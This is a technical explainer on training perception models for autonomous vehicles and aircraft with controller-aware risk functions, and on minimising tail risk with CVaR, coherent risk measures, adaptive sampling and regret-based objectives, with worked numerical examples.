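Choosing a route is a single decision, but a car or an aircraft acts on new predictions many times a minute. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) uses the car's controller in training a model that predicts the paths of other road users. One of its objectives compares what the car would do given the predicted paths with what it would do given the true ones, so an error that doesn't change the car's behaviour adds nothing to the training loss.

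Two errors can change a car's behaviour by the same amount, yet one may be harmless and the other fatal. For example, braking for no reason and failing to brake for a pedestrian may be equally far from the correct control. The harm also depends on what happens next, because a car that overlooks a pedestrian in one image may have plenty of time to react to the next one. The designer therefore has to follow the consequences of an error through time.

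Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, compute this harm for systems with two parts. A perception module estimates the current state from sensor data, such as a camera image, and a controller $g$ chooses an action based on that estimate. The controller already exists, and the aim is to train the perception module so that its unavoidable errors do as little harm as possible.

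Corso and colleagues first take the images out of the problem. In place of the perception module, they use a random process that adds an error $\epsilon$ to the true state $s$. The controller responds to $s + \epsilon$, and the system moves to a new state $s'$ with probability

$$T(s' \mid s,\, g(s + \epsilon))$$

This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, in which an agent takes an action in each state and incurs costs. Here the perception error takes the place of the controller's action, and an assumed error model gives the probability of each error in each state. Engineers can therefore calculate the long-term cost of a perception error with the well-established methods they use for actions.

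The calculation works backwards from the end of the simulated period. For each state and error, it produces the whole distribution of future cost, $Z(s, \epsilon)$, assuming that later errors follow the error model. Corso and colleagues then reduce this distribution to one number, the risk function:

$$\rho_\alpha(s, \epsilon) = \text{CVaR}_\alpha[Z(s, \epsilon)]$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the expected future cost. A larger $\alpha$ makes the estimate more cautious, which is useful because the trained module's errors won't exactly match the modeled errors.

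### Why unavoidable crashes get little weight

Suppose two aircraft are on a collision course. One has a camera and can climb out of the way if the camera detects the other aircraft at least two time steps before they would collide. At each step, the camera has a 50% chance of missing the other aircraft. The harm of a collision is 1, and $\alpha = 0$.

| Steps left | Expected cost after a detection | Expected cost after a miss | Difference |
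|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With one step left, the aircraft collide regardless of what the camera detects. With two steps left, a collision is certain if the camera misses the other aircraft. With three steps left, a miss leaves one more chance to detect it, and with four, a miss leaves two.

The last column is the weight that Corso and colleagues use to decide where the perception module needs more training data. For any state, it is the risk of the worst possible error minus the risk of no error:

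$$w(s) = \max_{\epsilon}\, \rho_\alpha(s, \epsilon) - \rho_\alpha(s, 0)$$

The weight resembles regret, since it leaves out the harm that would have happened anyway. A weight based only on danger, such as the factor that Ning and colleagues used for motorway traffic, would be largest with one step left, when better detection could no longer prevent the collision and extra training data would not help. Extra data help most when there is just enough time to react. Corso and colleagues found the same pattern in their aircraft simulation.

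The computed harm of a prediction error depends on what the designer counts as harm. Braking just before an unavoidable car crash can still reduce the speed of impact and save a life. If every crash is assigned a harm of 1, the calculation leaves out this benefit and gives no weight to the state just before the crash.

### Using the risk function in training

One use of the risk function is as an extra term in the loss:

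$$L_R(s, \hat{s}) = L(s, \hat{s}) + \lambda\, \rho_\alpha(s, \hat{s} - s)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, $\hat{s}$ is the estimated state, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the risk term. The ordinary loss pushes all errors towards zero, while the risk term pushes those that remain in the less harmful direction.

Corso and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. Suppose it leans 0.2 radians to one side. If the perception module estimates 0.4, the motor still pushes it back. If the module estimates 0, the motor does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. The squared error is the same in both cases, but the second error has a higher risk and therefore a higher total loss. An asymmetric loss with hand-picked weights could have a similar effect in this one state, but the risk function also determines which direction is worse in every other state.

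The aircraft detector needs an adjustment, because it reports another aircraft only if its confidence score exceeds a threshold. Small changes in the score usually make no difference to the outcome, so the risk is flat, just as regret is. Corso and colleagues replace the threshold with a gradual transition. If the score is $\hat{p}$, the risk is

$$\hat{p}\,\rho_\alpha(s, 0) + (1 - \hat{p})\,\rho_\alpha(s, 1)$$

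where an error of 0 means a detection and 1 means a miss. In the example above, raising the score from 0.4 to 0.5 reduces the risk by 0.1 with two steps left, by 0.025 with four, and not at all with one.

The other use is to generate training data. The designer draws random states, keeps each with a probability proportional to $w(s)$, and uses a simulator to produce the corresponding images. In the example, there would be twice as many images with two steps left as with three, and no images with one step left. This works only if the simulator can produce realistic images for any chosen state.

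### Results for the pendulum and the aircraft

In the pendulum experiments, a small neural network estimated the angle and speed from two consecutive images. Corso and colleagues measured how many of 500 time steps passed before the pendulum leaned more than 45 degrees. With 10,000 training examples with noisy images, the average was 234 steps after ordinary training and 492 with the risk term in the loss. To test choosing training examples by risk, they allowed only 50 examples. The average was 152 steps when the examples were spread evenly over the possible states and 500 when they were chosen by risk, so in the latter case the pendulum did not fall in any of the five repetitions.

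These are the best results from five settings of $\alpha$. The other settings averaged 391 to 489 steps for the loss and 273 to 438 for the data. All of these are above the averages for ordinary training, but results varied so much between repetitions that the smallest improvements may be due to chance. Performance fell when $\alpha$ was too high. Corso and colleagues think this is because extreme caution means assuming that the pendulum will fall whatever the network predicts now, so the accuracy of the prediction makes no difference.

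They also trained a detector for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to spot and avoid other aircraft. The aircraft's controller was loosely based on ACAS X. They tested the system in 1,000 encounters. If the aircraft did nothing, each would end in a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally of another aircraft. The table gives averages over three trials. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of aircraft that the system detects.

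| Training | Near mid-air collisions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Baseline | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk term in the loss | Slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Risk-driven data | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

The detector doesn't seem to have prevented more collisions simply by reporting aircraft more readily, because its precision and recall hardly changed. It found about as many aircraft as before, but more of them at moments when detection could help prevent a collision. In contrast, most of the benefit of Ferzana's adaptive weights for the robot came from greater caution.

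The data helped much more than the loss, perhaps because a risk term can only use the images already in the training set. Few of the evenly spread images would have shown another aircraft when detecting it was decisive.

Corso and colleagues did not compare their method with a simple rule for choosing the data, such as taking more images of aircraft that are close to a collision course. Part of the 33% may come from training on images that look more like the test encounters, which such a rule would also provide. They also measured precision only on images that contained another aircraft, so the results don't show how often the detector would report one in an empty sky. The risk function leaves out these false alarms because they do not cause collisions in the simulation, but they still do some harm. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*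 (2026) measures a false detection by the speed that a car loses because of it, and a missed object by the hardest braking that it makes necessary. A designer could add similar terms to the cost.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The risk function is valid only for the controller used to compute it. If engineers change the controller, a previously harmless error may become dangerous. Pham Cong and Ho found that the same change in what the detector reports can help one controller and hurt another. They also proved that no single ranking of the inputs can be best for two controllers that benefit from different ones. Engineers would therefore have to recompute the risk and probably retrain the perception module after each change. In the study by Corso and colleagues, computing the risk for the aircraft took less than 10 seconds, while training the detector took about 11 hours.

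The error model is harder to get right, because training changes the errors. In the example with two aircraft, if training reduces the probability of a miss from 50% to 10%, the weight with four steps left falls from 0.25 to 0.01. The original calculation therefore greatly overstated the importance of early detection.

It may also have understated it, because the calculation assumes that, given the state, a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. But a camera that cannot make out an aircraft against a bright cloud will probably miss it again a second later. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* describes a driving recording in which a tracking system reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds, or 39 images in a row. If such errors were independent and each had a 50% chance, a run that long would happen about once in 550 billion attempts. Corso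 and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover perception modules that combine information over time, as many real ones do.

Even a formal proof of safety depends on the error model. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) derives a condition under which a vehicle remains stable despite perception errors, but the result holds only if the real errors behave like the modelled ones. Corso and colleagues claim no guarantee and recommend further testing before deploying a system trained this way.

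The cost function is another simplification. For the aircraft, the cost is 150 minus the vertical separation in metres when they pass. Increasing the separation from 40 to 60 metres therefore reduces the cost by the same amount as increasing it from 110 to 130 metres, although only the first change avoids a near mid-air collision.

### Shortcuts for road traffic

The aircraft problem is small enough to solve on a grid. Its grid has 41 relative altitudes, 21 vertical speeds, 42 time steps and 3 previous advisories, which makes about 108,000 states. Describing ten other road users on a street takes 40 numbers, because each road user has a position and a speed in two directions. Even with five values for each number, a grid would have about 9 × 10²⁷ states. Corso and colleagues suggest approximating the risk function with a neural network but leave this to future work.

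Other researchers avoid the simulation and use geometry instead. A 3D object detector draws a box around each object, and training usually rewards the overlap with the true box. The score can be the same whether the predicted box leaves out the near side of a truck or the far side, though only the first error makes the truck seem further away than it is. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, give each point of the true box a weight of

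$$\left(\frac{d_{\text{centre}}}{d}\right)^k$$

where $d$ is the distance from the car to the point, $d_{\text{centre}}$ is the distance to the centre of the box, and $k$ sets the strength of the effect. For a truck that extends from 8 to 12 metres ahead, with $k = 2$, the nearest part has a weight of 1.56 and the furthest part 0.69.

Liao and colleagues report that adding this weighting to SparseDrive, a model that plans a car's path directly from sensor data, cut its collision rate by nearly 30%. The formula is a rule of thumb, but they have some evidence that this kind of geometry is correlated with harm. They had earlier developed a related score for detectors, which includes how well the predicted boxes cover the side of an object facing the car. Its correlation with the collision rate in simulation was 0.925, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure.

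Another shortcut is to look only one decision ahead. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) place an imaginary object at many points around the car and test whether it would change the planned action. The detector then examines at high resolution only the areas where it would, along with any detected objects on which the current action depends. In about 98% of images, the car chose the same action as it did with high resolution everywhere, using about a quarter of the pixels. The method is used to choose where to look while driving, but a map of these areas could in principle also provide weights for training. It would mark every place where an object affects the decision, regardless of how severe the harm from missing the object would be.

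### Acting on the estimated harm while the system runs

Training can't remove every dangerous error, so some researchers estimate the harm during operation. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, Antonante and colleagues (2023) do this after a monitor detects a failure. They construct a plausible alternative to the scene that the car perceives and compare how risky the planned path would be in each. If the path is about equally safe in both, the car can carry on despite the failure.

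In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use data to learn which true states could have produced a perception module's output. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of those states were the real one. They tested this on 45 simulated driving scenarios in which an adaptive cruise control had failed to stay safe. The correction made 33 of them safe and increased the average time to complete these by 2.8%. They suggest that the other 12 stayed unsafe because the set of possible states they had learned didn't always include the true one.

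A cruder response is to stop the car when the predicted risk of a collision is high. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this with a monitor trained to predict whether a planned path will lead to a collision. In simulation, this reduced one driving model's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%, but the collision rate doesn't show how often the car stopped unnecessarily.

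### A test on a real vehicle

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, took an approach similar to risk-driven data generation and tested the result on a full-size vehicle. They reconstructed real street scenes in a simulator and added a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. They sorted the scenes into four groups by how much time the car had to react. After each round of training, they gave a larger share of the new training data to the groups in which the model failed more often. If the failure rates were 60%, 30%, 20% and 10%, for example, the first group would get half of the new scenes and the last about 8%.

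This removes the need for an assumed error model, because the data are based on the current model's own failures. Luo and colleagues also generated scenes in which a rule-based driver could stop in time, to avoid using data on unavoidable crashes. After the same amount of training, a driving model called ReCogDrive planned a collision-free path in 75.1% of test cases, compared with 69.1% when every group received equal data. The rate was 72.3% when they measured the failure rates only once, after the first round.

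Half of the training scenes with a parked vehicle had no pedestrian. A model trained without these scenes had a higher collision-free rate, 94.4%, but mainly because it braked everywhere. In scenes with no pedestrian, its progress along the road fell from 0.67 to 0.22 of the normal amount.

The study also shows that judging predictions without letting the system act on them can be misleading. Training another model, AutoVLA, raised the share of collision-free plans from 26% to 58% when Luo and colleagues checked the plans at fixed points along a recorded drive. But when the model drove the simulated car itself, the same training raised its collision rate from 36% to 75%. Further training with the model in control reduced that rate to 12%.

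On a closed test track with a dummy pedestrian, the original ReCogDrive passed safely, without the safety driver having to brake, in one of five attempts. The version trained on recorded drives passed safely in four of five. If training had made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five. The version with extra training in control of the simulated car passed safely in only two of five, although it had done far better in simulation, with 86% safe passes against 43%.

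The most successful version mainly drove more slowly past the parked vehicle. Its median speed when the dummy appeared was 2.9 metres per second, compared with 4.0 for the original model. It also slowed down more afterwards, but none of the three versions stopped completely.

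## How is a model trained against its worst cases instead of its average?

Even if the loss reflects harm, a low average can hide a few disastrous errors among many small ones. Designers can avoid this by minimising conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction of cases. In effect, training then puts more weight on the examples the model currently handles worst. Minimising CVaR requires a different training procedure, because most examples fall outside that fraction and don't contribute to it. It can also favour vague predictions that are never badly wrong.

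### Value at risk and CVaR

Suppose a model has these losses on ten cases:

$$0,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 2,\ 2,\ 3,\ 10,\ 20$$

The mean of the ten losses is 4. Value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest number such that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the losses are less than or equal to it. At $\alpha = 0.8$, VaR is 3, because eight of the ten losses are 3 or less. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.8$ is the average of the worst 20% of losses, which is (10 + 20)/2 = 15. CVaR is 7.4 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 20 at $\alpha = 0.9$.

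VaR depends on how often large losses occur but not on how large they are. If the loss of 20 were 2,000 instead, VaR would still be 3, while CVaR would rise to 1,005.

In 2000, Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula that gives CVaR without first finding the tail:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\,[\max(0,\ L-\eta)]\right\}$$

Here $\eta$ is a trial threshold. For the ten losses and $\alpha = 0.8$, the formula gives the threshold plus half of the total excess above it. With a threshold of 3, the excess is 7 + 17 = 24, so the result is 3 + 24/2 = 15. A threshold of 2 gives 15.5 and a threshold of 12 gives 16. Every threshold from 3 to 10 gives the minimum of 15.

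The formula also works when the tail contains a fraction of a case. At $\alpha = 0.85$ the tail is one and a half cases, and CVaR is (20 + 10/2)/1.5, or about 16.7. A common shorthand for CVaR, the average of all losses at or above VaR, is correct for continuous distributions. But for the ten losses at $\alpha = 0.8$, it would include the 3 and give 11 instead of 15.

### Protection against a different mix of cases

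The same number comes from a calculation with weights. Give each of the $N$ examples a weight $q_i$, and choose the weights that make the weighted average as large as possible:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_q \left\{\sum_i q_i \ell_i \ :\ q_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i q_i = 1,\ \ q_i \le \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\right\}$$

No example's weight may exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its usual share. With ten examples and $\alpha = 0.8$, the usual share is 0.1 and the limit is 0.5. The least favourable weights are therefore 0.5 for each of the two worst losses, and the weighted average is again 15.

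Minimising CVaR guards against a change in the distribution of cases, as Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*. Suppose 10% of a car's recorded drives took place in fog, but the share in operation could reach 50%. As long as no recorded case becomes more than five times as common, the average loss after the change cannot exceed the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.8$.

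This is an example of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to minimise its average loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set. Designers can choose other sets, such as one based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which limits the total squared change in the weights instead of capping each weight separately.

CVaR training partly answers Varshney's objection that future cases may come from a different distribution. It does not help with situations missing from the records, because it only changes the weight of recorded cases. Curi and colleagues also acknowledge that the worst-case distribution it guards against may be too pessimistic to occur in practice.

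### What a sensible risk measure should satisfy

Researchers in finance call a risk measure coherent if it satisfies four axioms. *Risk–Averse Classification* (Vitt, Dentcheva and Xiong, 2018) applies these axioms to classification errors. In the table, $X$ and $Y$ are the uncertain losses of two models or components, and $\rho$ is the risk measure.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for safety |
|---|---|---|
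| Monotonicity | If $X \ge Y$ in every case, then $\rho(X) \ge \rho(Y)$ | A change that makes no case worse can't make the system look more dangerous |
| Translation equivariance | $\rho(X + a) = \rho(X) + a$ | A cost that occurs in every case counts at face value |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(tX) = t\rho(X)$ for $t > 0$ | The ranking of models does not depend on the units of loss |
| Convexity | $\rho(\gamma X + (1-\gamma)Y) \le \gamma\rho(X) + (1-\gamma)\rho(Y)$ for $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 | Combining components can't reveal danger that their separate values had hidden |

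Together with positive homogeneity, convexity implies that the value for a whole system is never more than the sum of the values for its parts. VaR lacks this property. Suppose each of two pumps independently has a 4% chance of a failure that causes a loss of 100. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the VaR of each pump is 0, but the VaR of the two together is 100 because there is a 7.8% chance that at least one fails. An engineer who checked only the VaR of each pump would miss this risk. The CVaR is 80 for each pump and about 103 for both, well below the sum of 160.

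Many people would consider one accident with 100 deaths more than 100 times as bad as an accident with one death. A designer who agrees can build this into the loss and still use a coherent measure, even though coherent measures are positively homogeneous.

Like CVaR, every coherent measure that gives finite values is the highest weighted average loss over some set of permitted weights. Choosing a coherent measure therefore also means choosing which changes in the distribution to guard against.

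### Alternatives to CVaR

The table compares several measures on the ten losses, first as they are and then with the largest loss increased from 20 to 40.

| Measure | Original losses | Largest loss increased to 40 | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| VaR, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 3 | 3 | No |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 15 | 25 | Yes |
| Mean plus variance | 40 | 142 | No |
| Mean plus upper semideviation | 6.2 | 9.8 | Yes |
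| Tilted loss, $t = 0.1$ | 6.5 | 18.9 | No |
| Worst case | 20 | 40 | Yes |

Mean plus variance penalizes unusually low losses as well as high ones, so it violates monotonicity. A model whose loss is always 2 gets a score of 2. If its loss drops to 0 in 10% of cases, the mean falls to 1.8 but the variance rises to 0.36. The score therefore gets worse, rising to 2.16, even though the loss didn't increase in any case.

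The upper semideviation avoids this by including only losses above the mean. In its simplest form it is the average of $\max(0, \ell_i - \text{mean})$, which is 2.2 for the ten losses. Vitt and colleagues note that adding it to the mean gives a coherent risk measure as long as its multiplier is at most 1. This measure emphasizes large losses much less than CVaR does. The two largest of the ten losses count 1.8 times as much as in an ordinary average and the others 0.8 times as much, and no loss can count more than twice as much.

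The tilted loss gives large losses exponentially more weight:

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\ell_i}\right)$$

*Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) explains that the tilted empirical risk approaches the ordinary average as $t$ goes to 0 and rises with $t$. For very large $t$, it approaches the worst case. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that researchers in optimisation have long used it as a smooth substitute for the maximum. Its smoothness makes training easier, and every example keeps some weight. At $t = 0.1$, the loss of 20 gets 38% of the total weight, the loss of 10 gets 14%, and each loss of 0 still gets 5%.

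The disadvantage is that the effect of $t$ depends on the units of the loss. If every loss doubles and $t$ stays at 0.1, the tilted loss roughly triples, from 6.5 to 19.8, whereas "the average of the worst 5%" has the same meaning in any units. Results for different values of $t$ are also hard to compare, because the lowest achievable tilted loss rises with $t$, as *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) proves.

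The worst case is coherent but depends on a single example. One wrong label or broken sensor could then determine the whole training.

### Why small batches contain too little of the tail

To train a model with parameters $\theta$, designers can insert its losses into the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and minimise over the parameters and the threshold together:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta}\ \ \eta + \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\ L_i(\theta) - \eta)$$

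Each step follows the slope of this objective (strictly, a subgradient, because the slope jumps where a loss crosses the threshold). Examples below the threshold do not affect the change in $\theta$, and those above it contribute $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as much as in ordinary training. The threshold rises if more than a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the examples exceed it and falls if fewer do. With $\alpha = 0.8$, that fraction is two of the ten losses. A threshold of 2 rises because three losses exceed it, and a threshold of 12 falls because only one does.

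If each loss is a convex function of the parameters, as in linear regression, so is the whole objective, and a computer can reliably find its minimum by using all the data at every step. Neural networks usually learn from small random batches instead. With $\alpha = 0.99$ and a batch of 100, the tail contains only one example on average. About 37% of batches contain no tail examples, so the model learns nothing from them. When a batch contains one, its gradient is 100 times the normal size. The parameters therefore alternate between not changing and changing by very large amounts, unless the designer makes the steps very small.

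An alternative is to compute CVaR separately within each batch, but this underestimates it. The CVaR of a single example is its loss, so for the ten losses, batches of one give an average of 4. Batches of five give an average of 13.4, still below the correct value of 15.

In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) derive limits on this bias. For convex losses, they prove that the number of gradient calculations their algorithms need does not depend on the size of the training set. In experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (photographs), the algorithms were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that use all the data at every step.

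### Sampling difficult examples more often

Curi and colleagues change which examples enter the batches. Their algorithm, Ada-CVaR, treats training as a game between a learner, which adjusts the model to reduce the loss, and a sampler, which chooses examples to increase it. It works as follows:

1. At first, the sampler draws every example with equal probability.
2. The learner takes an ordinary training step on the example it receives.
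3. The sampler increases that example's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss divided by its probability.
4. The sampler converts the weights into new probabilities, none of which may exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the usual share.

Dividing by the probability compensates for rarely drawn examples having fewer chances to gain weight. The limit in the last step is the same as in the reweighting definition of CVaR, so the algorithm starts by minimising the average and gradually moves towards CVaR. Difficult examples appear more often instead of having larger gradients, so the steps keep their normal size.

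The theory guarantees that the result approaches the lowest possible CVaR on the training data. After $T$ steps, the gap is at most proportional to $\sqrt{N \log N / T}$, so halving this bound takes four times as many steps. But the guarantee assumes that the learner can minimise any weighted average loss almost perfectly, which nobody can ensure for a neural network.

Curi and colleagues compared Ada-CVaR with ordinary training, minimising the CVaR formula directly, and minimising a smoothed version of it. On six regression data sets, they measured the average loss of the worst 1% of test cases. Ada-CVaR matched or beat the other methods on this measure and had the second-best average loss overall. On eight classification data sets, it was about as accurate as ordinary training but had a much lower CVaR. The results were similar for neural networks on three image collections, where its accuracy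 matched that of ordinary training.

Ada-CVaR also learned quickly, reaching 85% accuracy on the training data after 7 passes, compared with 9 for ordinary training and 21 for the smoothed version. Direct minimisation of the formula never got above 70%.

Average performance therefore hardly suffered in these tests, but models trained with Ada-CVaR still made about as many mistakes as those trained the ordinary way. Their lower CVaR suggests fewer very confident wrong predictions, which helps if a later step uses the probabilities to decide whether to raise an alarm. The lower CVaR doesn't show that the mistakes were less harmful, because the tests used standard losses, which don't measure how much harm a mistake causes.

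To test the protection against a different mix of cases, Curi and colleagues removed training examples from the more common class until it made up only 10% of the training set, and left the test set unchanged. Ada-CVaR then had the highest test accuracy of the four methods. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who knew the true class proportions could correct for them directly, so CVaR's advantage is that it does not require this knowledge.

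An adaptive sampler needs up-to-date losses, which can take a lot of computation to measure. When a robot learns in simulation, measuring the loss on one task takes a whole simulated run. Some researchers therefore train a second model to predict which tasks will have the highest losses, and train the robot on those. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows that these predictions describe the robot's performance before its latest update, which may have changed which tasks are hardest. Part of the resulting error grows with the size of the training step and remains even with unlimited data. Wen and colleagues instead train the second model to predict the losses after the update, and report better tail performance on simulated control tasks.

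### When vague predictions win

In the classification tests, models trained by minimising the formula directly had a lower CVaR than those trained with Ada-CVaR, but their accuracy was poor. Curi and colleagues found that these models gave nearly the same probability to every class.

CVaR can favour a classifier that has learned nothing over one that is usually right. A classifier that always predicts a 50% probability of danger has a log loss of 0.69 in every case, so its mean loss and its CVaR are both 0.69. Another classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 99% in 98% of cases, but only 1% in the other 2%. Its mean loss is 0.10, but its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.99$, the mean loss over the worst 1% of cases, is 4.6, which is far worse than the first classifier's.

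The uninformative classifier is a result of the objective, not the optimisation, since a better algorithm would find it more reliably. CVaR therefore needs a loss that also penalises useless predictions. Log loss doesn't measure the harm from a false alarm or an unnecessary shutdown.

One remedy is to minimise a weighted sum of the average and the CVaR. In the example, the accurate classifier wins if CVaR has less than about 13% of the weight. Another is to use CVaR only for harm and leave the rest of the objective as an average. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, do this for a simulated wheeled robot that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles:

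$$\min_{\mu}\ \ \mathbb{E}[\text{travel cost}] + \lambda\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[\text{cost of safety violations}]$$

Here $\mu$ is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of safety. A robot that never moved would have no collisions but a high travel cost. Enwerem and colleagues report that their robot reached the target more often and had fewer collisions than one trained on averages alone, so in this task greater caution did not make the robot less useful.

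### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

A designer also has to choose whether the tail contains the worst outcomes or the largest regrets, where regret is the difference between the outcome of a decision and the best outcome available. Mandi and colleagues compare the two choices on two pairs of routes, each with one route that always takes 30 minutes. In the first pair, the alternative usually takes 20 minutes, but one time in ten a delay at a railway crossing makes it 60. In the second, the alternative is the route with the rarely open tunnel from the previous section.

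| | Fixed route | Crossing route | Fixed route | Tunnel route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual travel time (90%) | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Rare travel time (10%) | 30 | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Average travel time | 30 | 24 | 30 | 36.5 |
| CVaR of travel time, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 30 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Usual regret | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Rare regret | 0 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| CVaR of regret, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 10 | 30 | 25 | 10 |

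For the crossing, both forms of CVaR favour the fixed route, although it is slower on average. For the tunnel, they disagree, and tail regret favours the tunnel route even though it is worse both on average and in its worst case. Its only advantage is that it avoids a missed opportunity.

Mandi and colleagues defend tail regret with the example of an investor who considers only the worst outcomes, and so avoids risky assets and misses large gains in good years. That concern is reasonable for investing, but the tail of outcomes seems a better measure for a single safety-critical decision, such as choosing an ambulance's route.

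Tail regret makes more sense than tail outcomes when a model is trained on many different decisions. Suppose one journey takes 90 minutes by even the best route, while another could take 10 minutes but takes 40 because of a bad prediction. The tail of outcomes would be full of journeys like the first, which no prediction could shorten, while the tail of regrets would include the second, which a better prediction could shorten. For the same reason, Corso and colleagues gave no weight to unavoidable collisions.

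Each recorded journey has only one outcome, so the data don't show how long it would have taken on the same morning with different luck. Mandi and colleagues therefore use the broader tail, calculating CVaR across all the journeys in the data. They prove that this overall CVaR is at least as high as the average of the separate CVaRs for each situation. For example, if half of the situations always have a regret of 0 and the other half always have 10, the separate CVaRs average 5, while the overall CVaR at $\alpha = 0.9$ is 10. A low overall CVaR therefore guarantees a low average of the separate CVaRs, but the overall tail includes situations in which the model always performs poorly as well as unlucky outcomes.

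### A smoother way to emphasise high regret

Exact CVaR gives an example either full weight or none, so a tiny change in its loss can move it into or out of the tail. Mandi and colleagues replace this sudden change with a gradual one. They add an entropy term to the calculation of the weights, which favours values between 0 and 1. In the version they mainly use, the weight of an example with loss $\ell_i$ is

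$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ell_i/\eta - 1)}}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold of the tail and $\beta$ sets how sharp the transition is. Take the ten losses again, with a threshold of 3. If $\beta = 10$, the losses of 10 and 20 have weights of almost exactly 1, the loss of 3 has 0.5, and the losses of 2 have only 0.03. If $\beta = 0.1$, all the weights lie between 0.47 and 0.64, so training is almost the same as minimising the average.

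Mandi and colleagues call the method RESTRO. For each batch, it calculates the SPO+ losses, the substitute for regret described in the previous section, takes their $\alpha$-quantile as the threshold, and multiplies each example's gradient by that example's weight. Once the model is in use, the system still makes one prediction and solves one ordinary optimisation problem for each decision, whereas many other risk-averse methods solve a harder problem each time.

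Besides the road network, Mandi and colleagues tested RESTRO on three problems: choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit (the knapsack problem), selecting investments, and scheduling ten tasks to minimise electricity costs. For each problem they used standard data and "uneven" data, in which some options were attractive on average but occasionally very bad. In the knapsack problem, for example, some heavy items were worth five times their usual value 80% of the time and a twentieth of it otherwise. The table gives the average regret of the worst 10% of test cases, averaged over five repetitions. For investments it shows only the uneven data, because this figure was 0.00 for every method on the standard data.

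| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | RESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, standard | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Knapsack, uneven | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |
| Investments, uneven | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Scheduling, standard | 166,331 | 159,213 | 157,177 |
| Scheduling, uneven | 242,105 | 238,958 | 227,849 |

On the standard data, the average and the tail conflict little, so RESTRO has little to improve. Mandi and colleagues chose $\beta$ by testing on separate data, and the best values for the standard data were usually small. On the uneven knapsack data, RESTRO reduced tail regret by 61% compared with SPO+, but by only 25% compared with squared error. Much of the reduction therefore came from removing tail regret that SPO+ had added. On the uneven road network, RESTRO's advantage over squared error was smaller than the variation between repetitions.

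RESTRO requires negligible extra computation compared with SPO+. Training on the uneven investment data took 11.3 seconds with RESTRO, 11.2 with SPO+, and 2.8 with squared error. How much RESTRO increases average regret is less clear, because Mandi and colleagues describe the average regret of SPO+ as low but include only tail regret in their tables.

They also prove that, with high probability, the tail regret on new cases is at most the smoothed training objective plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. The guarantee applies to a version that uses the whole training set and finds the threshold exactly. The practical version uses a separate quantile for each batch, and its results were nearly identical to those of a batch version with the exact threshold.

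### Different risk measures for different classes

In an alarm system, a single CVaR may emphasise the wrong errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 situations are dangerous and $\alpha = 0.9$. The tail contains 1,000 situations, so at least 900 are ordinary. Without a suitable severity weight, training would focus mainly on false alarms.

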